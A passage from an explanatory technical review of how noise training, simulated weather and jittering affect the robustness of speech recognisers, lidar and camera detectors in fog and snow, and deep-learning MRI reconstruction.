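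They trained one version of each model on clean speech and another on speech mixed with 24 classes of background sound. The test noises came from eight other classes. The table gives the word error rate in per cent, first after clean training and then after noise training.

| Language and model | Clean speech | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundanese, medium | 4.0 → 5.5 | 8.4 → 8.6 | 199.1 → 56.2 |
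| Sundanese, large | 3.7 → 4.1 | 6.6 → 5.9 | 79.9 → 41.4 |
| Javanese, medium | 25.4 → 26.9 | 33.9 → 32.4 | 225.4 → 111.9 |
| Javanese, large | 21.1 → 22.5 | 28.5 → 27.1 | 100.8 → 115.0 |

Noise training made all eight models in the study slightly worse on clean speech. In strong noise, six improved, but the large Javanese model and a faster version of it got worse. Even the best result in strong noise, 41.4%, is too poor for most uses. The noisy recordings appear to have replaced the clean ones in training, so training on both might have preserved more accuracy on clean speech.

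Augmentation can also help when the test recordings contain no added noise. In *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026), changing the speed of recordings and adding noise lowered the error rate of a small Whisper model from 34.4% to 27.1%. The experiment did not separate the effects of the two changes, and much of the benefit may come from less overfitting.

Pretraining and noise training can each reduce errors on noisy speech. *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech* (2026) studies the related task of finding when each word in a known transcript starts and ends. With Gaussian noise as strong as the speech, replacing traditional sound features with those of WavLM, a pretrained speech network, cut the average error from 273 to 136 milliseconds. Noise training lowered it further, to 96 milliseconds, even though music was the only sound added during training.

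None of these experiments adds noise training to a leading recogniser in a language it already handles well. The gain there could be much smaller, at least for ordinary background noise. The *FFASR* results suggest that recognisers still have more room to improve on distant speech with echoes.

### Cleaning the audio first

Instead of training the recogniser on noisy speech, a developer can first run the recording through a speech-enhancement network to remove noise or echoes. A typical network splits the recording into short time slices and frequency bands, estimates how much of each part is speech, weakens the rest and turns the result back into sound. Enhancement cannot add information about the words, but it can help a recogniser that has not learned to ignore noise.

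Putting an enhancement network before a modern recogniser often increases recognition errors. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested four recognisers on 500 mock medical consultations in English, in nine conditions with added noise and one without. MetricGAN+, a popular enhancement network, raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. With hospital noise at 10 decibels, for example, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. The researchers' company makes one of the recognisers, but that recogniser's error rate also rose with enhancement.

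That study used only one enhancement network, but *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) tested five on speech at −2.5 to 10 decibels, using seven recognisers and 20 human listeners. The table gives the percentage of words recognised correctly, after a deduction for inserted words.

| Listener or recogniser | Noisy speech | Best enhancement | Worst enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
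| People | 85.6 | 81.2 | 69.0 |
| QuartzNet | 58.2 | 72.7 | 59.7 |
| wav2vec2 | 70.2 | 81.1 | 68.5 |
| Parakeet | 95.0 | 89.8 | 73.4 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 94.1 | 91.4 | 77.9 |

Enhancement helped the older recognisers, QuartzNet and wav2vec2, but all five enhancement networks made Parakeet, Whisper and the human listeners less accurate. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that Parakeet and Whisper were trained on plenty of noisy speech but not on speech distorted by enhancement. If so, enhancement replaces a measurement error that was in their training data with one that was not. Sound quality is also a poor guide to accuracy. The enhancement network SGMSE+ scored highest on one of two automatic measures of sound quality, but it gave the lowest word accuracy for people and for all seven recognisers.

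Mixing some of the original recording back into the cleaned one partly remedies this by making the distortions less prominent. Better training data for the enhancement network can also help. In *Training DeepFilterNet with Accurate Room Acoustic Simulations Improves Single-Channel Speech Enhancement*, Milo, Götz and colleagues (2026) used measured room responses to test a network that removes both noise and echoes. An NVIDIA recogniser had an error rate of 16.7% on the unprocessed speech. Enhancement lowered it to 14.5% when the network had trained on simple simulated rooms from the collection that Ko and colleagues released, and to 12.7% when it had trained on detailed simulated rooms. With less training speech, the simple rooms brought almost no gain.

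Enhancement can help more when several microphones record the same scene, because differences between their signals help to separate voices. In the six-microphone study by Götz and colleagues, the median error rate was 73% to 88% without enhancement, and the best network reduced it to roughly 10% overall. The recogniser was trained on audiobooks, and many of the test recordings contained overlapping speakers, so enhancement would probably help a modern recogniser less on recordings of a single speaker.

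Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often suppress noise before an app receives the sound, so developers may be using enhancement without knowing it. Comparing error rates on the actual device with noise suppression on and off is a simple test to run before retraining a model.

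## Laser scanners and cameras on cars in fog, snow and rain

Developers of self-driving cars have far less real fog and snow to learn from than speech developers have real noise, because they have to wait for bad weather and fewer people are on the road when it comes. Many researchers therefore add simulated weather to recordings made in clear conditions. They can test whether this works by using several collections of real bad-weather recordings.

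### How a lidar measures distance

A lidar is a laser scanner that sends out short pulses of infrared light and times their echoes. The distance to an object is

R = c·t/2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo arrives. The formula divides by 2 because the pulse travels to the object and back. Light covers about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 metres away. Each echo becomes one point in a three-dimensional scan, and a detection network uses these points to draw a box around each car, cyclist or pedestrian.

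Fog multiplies the power of an object's echo by exp(−2αR), where α describes how quickly the fog weakens light. The table gives the share of the clear-weather echo that remains.

| Visibility | α per metre | Object at 10 m | Object at 30 m | Object at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.005 | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 67% | 30% | 9% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 30% | 2.7% | 0.07% |

Fog droplets also scatter some light straight back, mostly from close to the sensor. A typical lidar reports only the one to three strongest echoes of each pulse. If it reports only one, and the fog's echo is stronger than the echo from another car, the scan contains a false point in mid-air and no point on the car. This is more like a dead pixel than sensor noise, because the reading no longer depends on the car.

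### Adding fog to a clear scan

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, turned this physics into a program that changes a clear-weather scan one point at a time. For a point at distance R₀ with recorded intensity i, it works as follows:

1. Compute the object's weakened echo, i·exp(−2αR₀).
2. Compute the fog's echo at every distance up to R₀, in steps of 10 centimetres.
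3. Find the distance at which the fog's echo is strongest.
4. If the object's echo is at least as strong, keep the point in place and reduce its intensity.
5. Otherwise, move the point along the beam to the distance found in step 3 and give it the intensity of the fog's echo.

In step 5, the program also multiplies the new distance by a random factor between ½ and 2. Without this, the false points would form a neat circle around the sensor.

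The calculation explains why real scans of one foggy scene showed false points only on the right side of the road, where the ground was open. The hill on the left was close enough to return a stronger echo than the fog.

The program assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere, although real fog can be patchy. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) concludes that modelling droplet sizes precisely is most useful for dense fog.

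Hahner and colleagues used the Seeing Through Fog dataset, which comes from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). They trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scenes, with and without simulated fog, and tested them on real fog. The table gives the average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 100, first without and then with simulated fog in training.

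| Detector | Dense fog | Light fog | Clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 → 47.4 | 70.2 → 71.0 | 77.1 → 76.8 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 → 48.0 | 71.5 → 70.8 | 76.5 → 76.6 |
| SECOND | 43.0 → 44.0 | 70.1 → 69.6 | 75.2 → 76.0 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 → 42.8 | 65.9 → 67.8 | 73.8 → 73.9 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 → 39.1 | 68.5 → 69.0 | 74.6 → 74.6 |

Training on simulated fog improved all five detectors in dense fog and barely lowered their scores in clear weather. But the gains were only 1.0 to 4.6 points. Detectors trained on clear weather scored 31 to 39 points lower in dense fog than in clear weather, so simulated fog closed only 3% to 13% of that gap. In light fog, two of the five detectors got slightly worse. At detecting pedestrians in dense fog, three improved and two got worse.

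### Snowflakes and wet roads

Snow needs a different simulation because a beam may hit a few separate flakes or none. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) place simulated flakes at random around the sensor, with sizes and numbers that depend on the snowfall rate. For each beam, they compute the share of the beam's width that each flake blocks. The strength of a flake's echo is proportional to this share divided by the square of the flake's distance from the sensor.

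A small snowflake close to the sensor can hide a car. If both reflect light equally well, a flake 3 metres away that blocks 1% of the beam returns about as much light as a car 30 metres away that receives the other 99%. The program keeps the car's point at a lower intensity if the car's echo is stronger, and otherwise replaces it with a point at the flake.

Snowy roads are often wet, and a film of water reflects much of the light away from the sensor like a mirror. A second program therefore reduces the intensity of the points on the road and deletes those too faint for the sensor to detect.

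Hahner and colleagues added this weather to every tenth training scan. They tested seven detectors on real snow from Seeing Through Fog, with three training runs for each. The table shows the published results for cars, averaged over the seven detectors. The scores are lower than in the fog study partly because the predicted boxes had to fit more closely.

| Training or processing | Heavy snow | Light snow | Clear weather |
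|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans only | 36.9 | 38.9 | 42.8 |
| Simulated fog | 36.6 | 38.7 | 42.1 |
| Earlier snow simulation (LISA) | 36.4 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| New simulation of snow and wet ground | 38.0 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Filter that removes isolated points | 35.9 | 36.3 | 39.3 |

Training on the new simulation closed about a fifth of the accuracy gap between heavy snow and clear weather. The best detector, PV-RCNN, improved from 39.7 to 41.8 in heavy snow, closing over a third of its gap. Clear-weather accuracy did not change on average.

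Training on fog did not help with snow. How the snow was simulated also mattered. LISA weakens every point according to its distance, whereas the new program weakens only those whose beams hit a flake. The filter did worst because it also removed points on real objects.

### Why heavy snow can look easy

These gaps may not measure the effect of the weather alone, because the snowy and clear recordings show different scenes. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that scene differences can even make detectors score better in heavier snow. They tested five detectors on 30,104 labelled cars from winter drives in Michigan, and average precision rose with the number of points in a scan that came from falling snow.

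Cars in heavier snow returned more points, which made them easier to detect. Yang and Bos think the main reason is snow lying on the cars. The snow makes a car larger and scatters light in all directions, while smooth paint can reflect a slanting pulse away from the sensor. Simulations of falling snow leave this effect out.

The falling snow itself still hurt detection. When Yang and Bos filtered it out of the Michigan scans, average precision improved by a mean of 6.72%, but the rise with snowfall remained. On a Canadian dataset with fewer snow points, filtering made almost no difference. These findings and the earlier filter's poor results suggest that filtering is worthwhile only when the snow is heavy and the filter doesn't remove points from real objects.

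Comparing training methods on the same bad-weather recordings is a fairer way to judge them. The gains in the tables above come from such comparisons, so they are more reliable than the percentages of the gap.

### Simulated snow compared with real snow

In *ReaLiTy and LADS*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains from simulated snow. They first altered clear scans with a physical model of snow, then used a network to adjust the brightness of the points to resemble real recordings. They trained PV-RCNN on several mixtures of scans and tested it on real snow from the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), which contains 75 sequences covering more than 20 kilometres, from three days of driving around Waterloo, Ontario.

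The table gives average precision. The clear scans come from KITTI, an older driving collection.

| Training scans | Cars | Pedestrians | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 clear | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| 4,000 with simulated snow | 28.4 | 25.8 | 27.4 |
| 2,000 clear and 2,000 with real snow | 32.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 |
| 2,000 with simulated and 2,000 with real snow | 39.5 | 34.9 | 37.8 |
| 4,000 with real snow | 47.9 | 41.6 | 44.3 |

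For cars, simulated snow closed 53% of the gap between training on clear scans and training on real snow, but much of that gap may be unrelated to snow. KITTI used a scanner with 64 lasers, while the Canadian cars used one with 32, and the roads and vehicles also differed. The network that adjusts brightness may have learned to imitate the Canadian scanner as well as the snow. Hahner and colleagues trained and tested with the same scanner, which may be why both their gap and their gain were smaller.

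Real scans of snow were still better training data than simulated ones. Replacing half of the 4,000 real scans with simulated ones lowered the score for cars from 47.9 to 39.5. Anand and colleagues did not report the effect of adding simulated scans to all 4,000 real ones, which would be more useful to a developer who already has some real data.

### Cameras in simulated and real fog

Fog affects a camera differently. It dims the light from an object and adds grey light from the air in front of it. The standard formula for a pixel's value is

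I = J·T + A·(1 − T), with T = exp(−α·d)

Here J is the value in clear weather, A is the brightness of the fog and d is the distance to the object. With α at 0.02 per metre, T is 0.30 for a car 60 metres away, so the car keeps 30% of its contrast. A lidar echo from the same car would keep 9% of its power, because the laser light crosses the fog twice.

Mohamed and Huang (2026) used this formula in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* to add fog to about 270,000 clear images from the robotaxi company Waymo. They trained Faster R-CNN on either the clear or the foggy versions and tested it on clear images, simulated fog and 1,140 real foggy images from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. The table gives mean average precision for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists on a scale from 0 to 100.

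| Training images | Clear weather | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 6.5 |
| Fog with 150 m visibility | 29.3 | 31.9 | 6.3 |
| Fog with 50 to 300 m visibility | 30.8 | 31.9 | 5.9 |

Training on simulated fog recovered almost 80% of the accuracy lost in simulated fog, but none of the accuracy lost in real fog. It also lowered the score on clear images by 2.7 to 4.2 points. The real-fog images came from a different camera and region, which probably explains much of their very low scores and could have hidden a small benefit. Another fog simulator, applied to KITTI, gave no improvement either.

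Twenty-two people judged Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog images more realistic than the other simulator's 93% of the time, but detectors pretrained on Mohamed and Huang's images did no better after fine-tuning on real fog.

Fine-tuning on only about 800 of the real foggy images helped far more, giving a score of 25.5 on images kept for testing. The network also learned about the new camera and roads from those images, so adapting to fog explains only part of the improvement.

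Pretraining on the simulated Waymo fog before this fine-tuning lowered the score to between 24.5 and 24.9. When Mohamed and Huang made the fine-tuning steps ten times as large, the score rose to between 25.7 and 26.1. They compared step sizes on the test images and did not report a network trained only on real fog with the larger steps. The small advantage may therefore come from the choice of step size rather than the simulated fog.

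### Weather learned from examples

A developer can train a second network to imitate the weather instead of writing a formula for it. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested this on small pictures of traffic signs in 14 categories. Their generator takes a clear picture and a list of numbers that control the weather, and returns a snowy or rainy version.

They chose these control numbers in three main ways. The first, which takes the least computation, draws them at random. The second tries ten random sets and keeps the one that causes the largest classification loss. The third adjusts the numbers in ten steps, each chosen to increase the loss. In every case, the classifier trains on both the clear picture and the altered one.

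The table gives accuracy and calibration error in per cent at the highest of five severity levels. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training method | Accuracy in snow | Calibration error in snow | Accuracy in rain | Calibration error in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Below 70 | Above 30 | 57.9 | Above 30 |
| AugMix | About 55 | 32 | 29.7 | 54.6 |
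| Random learned weather | 76.1 | About 20 | 59.2 | 20–22 |
| Searched learned weather | 75.8 | About 20 | 62.8 | 20.6 |

Learned weather made the classifiers more accurate in snow and better calibrated in both snow and rain. In the heaviest rain, random variation raised accuracy by only 1.3 points over ordinary training. Training on milder weather worked better there, giving accuracies of 66.1% with random variation and 70.2% with the search. In heavy snow, training on severe weather worked better.

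Training took longest with the search, less time with the choice among ten sets, and the least with random variation. None of the three slows the finished classifier. Random variation is probably the best first choice, because the search had a statistically significant advantage in only one of four comparisons, accuracy in rain.

The test does not show whether learned weather is better than hand-written weather. AugMix contains no snow or rain, while the generator seems to have learned from the same kind of weather as in the test, so this is close to matched training. The test also used AugMix without the part that encourages consistent predictions. A physical simulation of snow or rain would be a fairer comparison. The weather in the test pictures was also simulated, and given the results with camera fog, a gain on simulated weather is weak evidence about real roads.

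### When the echo is missing

Training can teach a detector to ignore false points, but it cannot restore a car's echo that the scanner never reported. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often such echoes go missing. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar scanner and made patches of fog with a fog machine. The scanner saved the full signal over time, so they could compare each echo in fog with one recorded before the fog.

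In the hardest condition, the average object echo had less than 40% of its clear-weather strength. The object's echo was the strongest for only 11.6% of the beams aimed at it and among the three strongest for 34.9%, compared with 87.1% in the mildest fog. A scanner that reports one echo per beam would therefore lose most of the car's surface before any network receives the scan.

A detector may still find the car from the few points that remain, or infer its presence from the surrounding scene. Saving the full signal could help more, because it may contain echoes too weak for the scanner to report. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published results for detectors that use the full signal, and in some beams the car's echo may be too faint to separate from the background.

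### Adding radar and a camera

Fog weakens radar signals far less than lidar signals because radar uses much longer waves. Radar images are coarser, so researchers often combine the two sensors. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, tested such combinations on K-Radar, a dataset recorded in seven real weather conditions. They trained detectors on normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested them on those three conditions and the four not used in training.

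Even with radar, two leading detectors, L4DR and V2X-R, did worse in conditions absent from their training data than when training included those conditions. Li and colleagues' method uses the radar signal to adjust the network's internal description of a lidar scan to resemble one from normal weather. The table compares its average precision with that of L4DR.

| Weather | In training? | L4DR | New method |
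|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 44.7 | 49.9 |
| Rain | Yes | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| Sleet | Yes | 36.5 | 44.7 |
| Overcast | No | 49.9 | 65.7 |
| Fog | No | 36.7 | 41.9 |
| Light snow | No | 29.6 | 35.1 |
| Heavy snow | No | 21.9 | 26.3 |

The new method gained 4 to 16 points on the conditions left out of training, but its score in heavy snow was still about half its score in normal weather. Part of this difference may again come from the scenes recorded in each condition rather than from the weather itself. On a measure that ignores height, the same detector scored 88.8 in fog and 68.4 in normal weather, and fog is unlikely to have made detection easier.

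A camera can add detail when lidar and radar return few points, unless snow or water covers its lens. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, found that simply adding a camera to two lidar-and-radar detectors helped in normal weather but helped little, or even hurt, in bad weather. They therefore trained a small network to estimate how reliable each part of the camera image is.

People label whole images as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked. The system learns from the clear and fully blocked images when camera features match lidar-radar features, and it uses the quality of the match to mark unreliable areas in all the images. The detector reduces the influence of those areas to as little as a fifth of normal. The method raised average precision by up to 7.4 points over the versions without a camera. It can stop a blocked camera from misleading the detector, but a fully blocked camera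 still provides no useful information about the road.

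## Medical scanners: reconstructing images from noisy measurements

Software has to compute a medical scanner's images from its raw readings. When a deep network does this, a measurement error can add or remove anatomical detail in the image that a doctor examines.

Most of the research concerns magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner uses magnets and radio waves to measure how strongly different wave patterns, or spatial frequencies, are present in a slice of the body. A full set of readings takes a long time, and patients find it hard to lie still, so hospitals speed up scans by skipping some readings. At an acceleration factor of 4, the scanner records about a quarter of the full set.

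### Fewer measurements than pixels

Recovering an image from such readings is an inverse problem:

y = A·x + e

Here x is the list of pixel values, A is a matrix that describes how the scanner measures, e is the measurement error and y is the list of readings. In MRI, A weights the image by the sensitivity of each receiver coil, converts it to spatial frequencies and drops the frequencies the scanner skips. The scanner often takes far fewer readings than there are pixels, so many images fit the same y.

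Suppose an image is a row of four pixels and the scanner records three numbers: the sum of all four, the first minus the third, and the second minus the fourth. It does not measure the fastest-varying pattern, in which bright and dark pixels alternate.

| Image | Sum | First − third | Second − fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 4, 6, 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 4, 6, 4.1 | 20.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

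The first two images give identical readings, so no method can distinguish them using y alone. The kernel of A is the set of image changes that leave y unchanged. The third image differs from the first by about 1 in every pixel, but its readings differ by only 0.1, which noise could easily hide.

A reconstruction method uses prior knowledge to choose among the possible images, and a network learns that knowledge from its training scans. If the knowledge does not suit the patient, the network may add or remove realistic-looking details. Doctors call these errors hallucinations, and the risk rises with the acceleration factor, according to the review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (2025).

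The example also shows why accuracy can conflict with stability. A method that reconstructs both the first and the third image correctly must change every pixel by about 1 when two readings change by 0.1. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in general, any method that accurately recovers two images whose difference is close to the kernel must be unstable for some inputs. It can then show false details or miss real ones.

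### A warning about tiny changes

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs images from X-rays taken at many angles. They searched for a small change r to the image that altered the network's output f as much as possible, by maximising

½‖f(y + A·r) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)·‖r‖²

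The first term rewards damage to the reconstruction, and the second penalises large changes. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

They report that changes people could barely see caused severe artefacts in four of the networks. The smallest change to the input of Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, produced an image that still looked plausible, so a doctor might not notice the error. With AUTOMAP, a network for brain scans, a small heart symbol that the researchers had added to the image gradually disappeared as the change grew. A classical method handled the same changes well.

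They also added card symbols and letters to the images to represent small details such as tumours. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them. Deep MRI reproduced them clearly, although its training images contained no such symbols. A network can therefore preserve new details and still be very sensitive to tiny changes.

In a third test, they gave the networks more readings than in training, which should improve the images. Of the five networks that could accept the extra readings, only one produced better images. Three produced worse ones, and one produced images of about the same quality.

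Antun and colleagues did not measure how often harmful changes occur in practice. Random scanner noise rarely points in the most harmful direction, so a search for the worst change is weak evidence of how such noise affects reconstruction.

### A reply with more than 25 networks

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that looks for the image with the least change between neighbouring pixels that still fits the readings:

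minimise ‖∇x‖₁ subject to ‖A·x − y‖ ≤ η

Here ∇x lists the differences between neighbouring pixels, and η is the size of the noise. In the four-pixel example, this method would choose 5, 5, 5, 5 over 6, 4, 6, 4. That is a good choice if most images have large uniform areas, but the method would erase a real alternating pattern.

Genzel and colleagues searched separately for the worst noise of a fixed size for each method. They therefore tested the classical method, too, on noise designed to harm it, which is a fairer comparison than using noise designed to harm a network.

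The table gives their results for knee scans from fastMRI, a large public collection. They reconstructed 102,400 pixels from 17,178 readings. The table shows the average size of the error as a percentage of the size of the image, and the noise as a percentage of the size of the readings. The U-Net cleans up a rough first reconstruction. The iterative network alternates between cleaning up the image and adjusting it to fit the readings better.

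| Method | No added noise | 1% worst-case noise | 2.5% worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.4 | 10.3 | 13.0 |
| U-Net | 8.2 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| Iterative network | 7.1 | 7.7 | 9.2 |

Both networks were more accurate than the classical method at every noise level, and their errors grew less as noise increased. In each of the other experiments, at least one network was about as robust as the classical method or more robust.

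Random noise did much less harm than worst-case noise. In simulated MRI scans of ellipses with 8% noise, the iterative network's error was 2.5% when the noise was random and 19.0% in the worst case. Total variation, a classical method, had errors of 5.5% and 20.7%, so the large gap is not unique to neural networks. The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* (2023) also cites work by Darestani and colleagues, who found that classical methods are sensitive to small changes.

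The methods still damaged images in different ways. On the knee scans, total variation blurred fine details. The networks kept the image sharp, but under strong worst-case noise they added tiny vessel-like structures in the fat around the joint. A doctor can see that an image is blurred, but may mistake a false vessel in a sharp image for a real one.

### The "inverse crime"

All the networks in these main tests were trained with added Gaussian noise of varying strength, a method that researchers on inverse problems call jittering. Genzel and colleagues argue that leaving it out is an "inverse crime", the established term for testing a reconstruction method on simulated readings without noise. Recovery then looks almost perfect but can fail on noisy readings.

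Real scans do not automatically avoid the problem. Developers usually make training examples in three steps:

1. Record a complete scan and compute an image from it, which becomes the target.
2. Delete most of the readings.
3. Train the network to reproduce the target from the remaining readings.

The remaining readings contain noise, but the target was computed from the same readings and contains that noise too, so removing it does not reduce the network's training loss. Similarly, if the one-weight predictor's label contains the same noise as the reading, the best slope is 1, as with clean data.

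To test the importance of jittering, Genzel and colleagues trained the iterative network with and without it on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, using 300 readings per image. Only the network trained without jittering showed a sharp rise in error, at about 15% worst-case noise.

That noise level is high, and the published curves are for a single digit rather than a medical scan. A second comparison used simulated CT scans of ellipses with only 1% worst-case noise. The U-Net trained without noise amplified distortions that were almost invisible in the rough first reconstruction, while the version trained with noise was clearly better.

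### Why the two studies are hard to compare

A lack of noise in training cannot fully explain why Antun and colleagues' networks failed, because AUTOMAP had trained with white noise added to its readings and still failed. The studies also differed in other ways.

| | Antun and colleagues | Genzel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Six based on published designs | More than 25, all trained for the study |
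| Harmful change | Usually made to the image, with a penalty on its size | Made to the readings, with a fixed limit on its size |
| Classical method | Tested with changes designed for the networks | Tested with noise designed for that method |
| Main results | Example images | Average errors and example images |

The choice of readings also matters. In their main knee experiment, Genzel and colleagues took readings along lines that crossed at the centre of the frequency table. When they used parallel lines instead, as in the original fastMRI competition, worst-case noise caused visible streaks with both a network and total variation, even though the parallel lines covered more of the table (about 23%, compared with 17%). The parallel lines left out more of the information about vertical features, so a small change in the readings could greatly change how those features appeared.

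The reply shows that deep networks can be as stable as a good classical method under changes of limited size. It does not test two of the earlier warnings, that networks can lose small new details and can fail to benefit from extra readings. A small but important mistake can also be hidden in an average error. Genzel and colleagues note that even the winning networks in the fastMRI competition failed to show certain tiny abnormalities.

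### How much noise to add

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, proved that jittering protects against the worst possible noise in a simple denoising problem, even though the noise it adds is random. In that problem, A leaves the image unchanged, the reconstruction method is linear, and the clean signals vary in only d independent directions, where d is large.

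Scale the signal so that the average of its squared length is 1. Let s be the average squared length of the sensor noise along the d signal directions, and let ε be the greatest length of a worst-case change, with ε below 1. The best method removes everything outside the signal directions and multiplies the rest by a slope below 1. Jittering gives exactly this method if the added Gaussian noise has an average squared length along the signal directions of

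j = [ε²·s + ε·√s·√(1 + s − ε²)] / (1 − ε²)

The learned slope is then 1/(1 + s + j), as in the one-weight predictor with a total noise variance of s + j. The variance to add to each input value is j/d.

For example, if s = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives j = 0.3125/0.75, or about 0.42. The table compares the resulting squared errors with those of ordinary training, which already includes the sensor noise.

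| Training | Slope | Error with sensor noise only | Error with the worst change added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| With jittering | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Protecting against the worst-case change therefore somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary noisy readings. The loss grows with ε, because the error without a worst-case change is s/(1 + s − ε²).

The result is weaker when the scanner records some patterns more strongly than others. Singular values measure these strengths, and in the four-pixel example the alternating pattern has a singular value of zero. If all the singular values are equal, jittering still gives the best linear method. If they differ, jittering usually gives each pattern a slope slightly different from the one the best method needs. Krainovic and colleagues have a formula for the best method in these cases, which agrees with their simulations, but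 they have not proved it.

Their experiments with U-Nets fit this pattern. For removing noise from photographs, jittering protected about as well as adversarial training. For removing blur and for 4-fold accelerated knee scans, jittering was clearly better than ordinary training but not as good as adversarial training. Jittering took about as long as ordinary training, while adversarial training takes several times longer because it searches for harmful changes.

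Jittering also made the images smoother, especially when the added noise was strong. This is a serious drawback if the scan needs to show a small lesion. Developers should choose the noise level using separate validation scans, and check the images as well as the average error.

Krainovic and colleagues suggest that the slight noise in real training data already makes networks somewhat more robust. This may not hold for typical MRI training data, because the targets contain the same noise as the inputs.

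### Another scanner, body part or setting

Hospital MRI scanners differ in magnet strength, receiver coils and scan settings. Weaker magnets give noisier readings, which adding noise to the training data can imitate. But scan settings also change which tissues look bright, and knees and brains are shaped differently. These differences are in the images themselves, so adding noise is a poor substitute for training on examples of them.

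Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, tested the alternative of training on more varied real scans. They trained networks on 13 combined datasets, totaling 413,000 image slices, then tested them on four other datasets that differed from the training data in features such as scanner manufacturer, body part, viewing direction and scan settings.

For all three network designs tested, training on varied data gave clearly better images on the four unfamiliar datasets than training on fastMRI knees or brains alone, and it did not reduce accuracy on fastMRI. On brain scans viewed from the side, one design performed nearly as well as a network trained on that dataset, but in many other cases a gap remained.

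The gains were larger when the training scans were more similar to the test scans, much as Mintun and colleagues found for corrupted photographs.

#### Acceleration factors

Lin and Heckel also trained separate U-Nets on knee scans with different acceleration factors and tested them all at a factor of 3. The table gives their structural similarity scores, which measure how closely local patterns match those in the complete scan, with 1 being a perfect match.

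| Acceleration in training | Score at a factor of 3 | Score at the training factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 2, 4, 8 and 16 together | 0.912 | 0.829 to 0.944 |
| 2 | 0.906 | 0.945 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.903 |
| 8 | 0.834 | 0.867 |
| 16 | 0.758 | 0.828 |

The network trained at 16-fold acceleration did worse when it received several times as many readings, which supports Antun and colleagues' warning. Training on all four factors closed 40% of the gap between the best single-factor network and one trained at 3-fold. Performance at the original factors barely fell, so developers have little reason to train on only one.

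#### Overtraining and disease

Long training can reduce the benefit on unfamiliar scans. A U-Net trained on one type of brain scan improved on knee scans for 15 passes through the data, then got worse, while its accuracy on brain scans kept rising slightly. Lin and Heckel call this distributional overfitting. A test set from the training hospital would not reveal it, so developers need a few scans from elsewhere to decide when to stop training.

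Disease was a smaller problem in Lin and Heckel's tests. Networks trained only on brain scans without abnormalities reconstructed abnormal areas about as well as networks whose training also included abnormal scans. For small abnormalities, one network design averaged about 0.948 on structural similarity within the affected area, whichever way it was trained. Lin and Heckel think this is because networks learn local patterns, which also occur in healthy tissue. Still, the two versions of that design differed on some of the hardest cases.

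Neither Lin and Heckel nor Krainovic and colleagues directly compared training on varied real scans with adding noise during training. Their results suggest the methods are complementary, because varied scans cover changes in anatomy and settings, while added noise reduces sensitivity to small errors in the measurements.

### Training on simulated scans

Varied real scans are hard to collect because hospitals rarely keep the raw readings. For bones, joints and muscles, *MosaicMRI* (2026) notes that comprehensive public data have been largely missing. Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, therefore made about a million training examples from ordinary photographs. For each one, their program does the following:

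1. Combine two colour channels of a photograph into an image with the two-part values that MRI uses.
2. Generate a random set of receiver coils and compute what each would record.
3. Add Gaussian noise, covering a wide range of signal-to-noise ratios across the examples.
4. Compute the target image from the complete noisy readings.
5. Delete readings to obtain the input.

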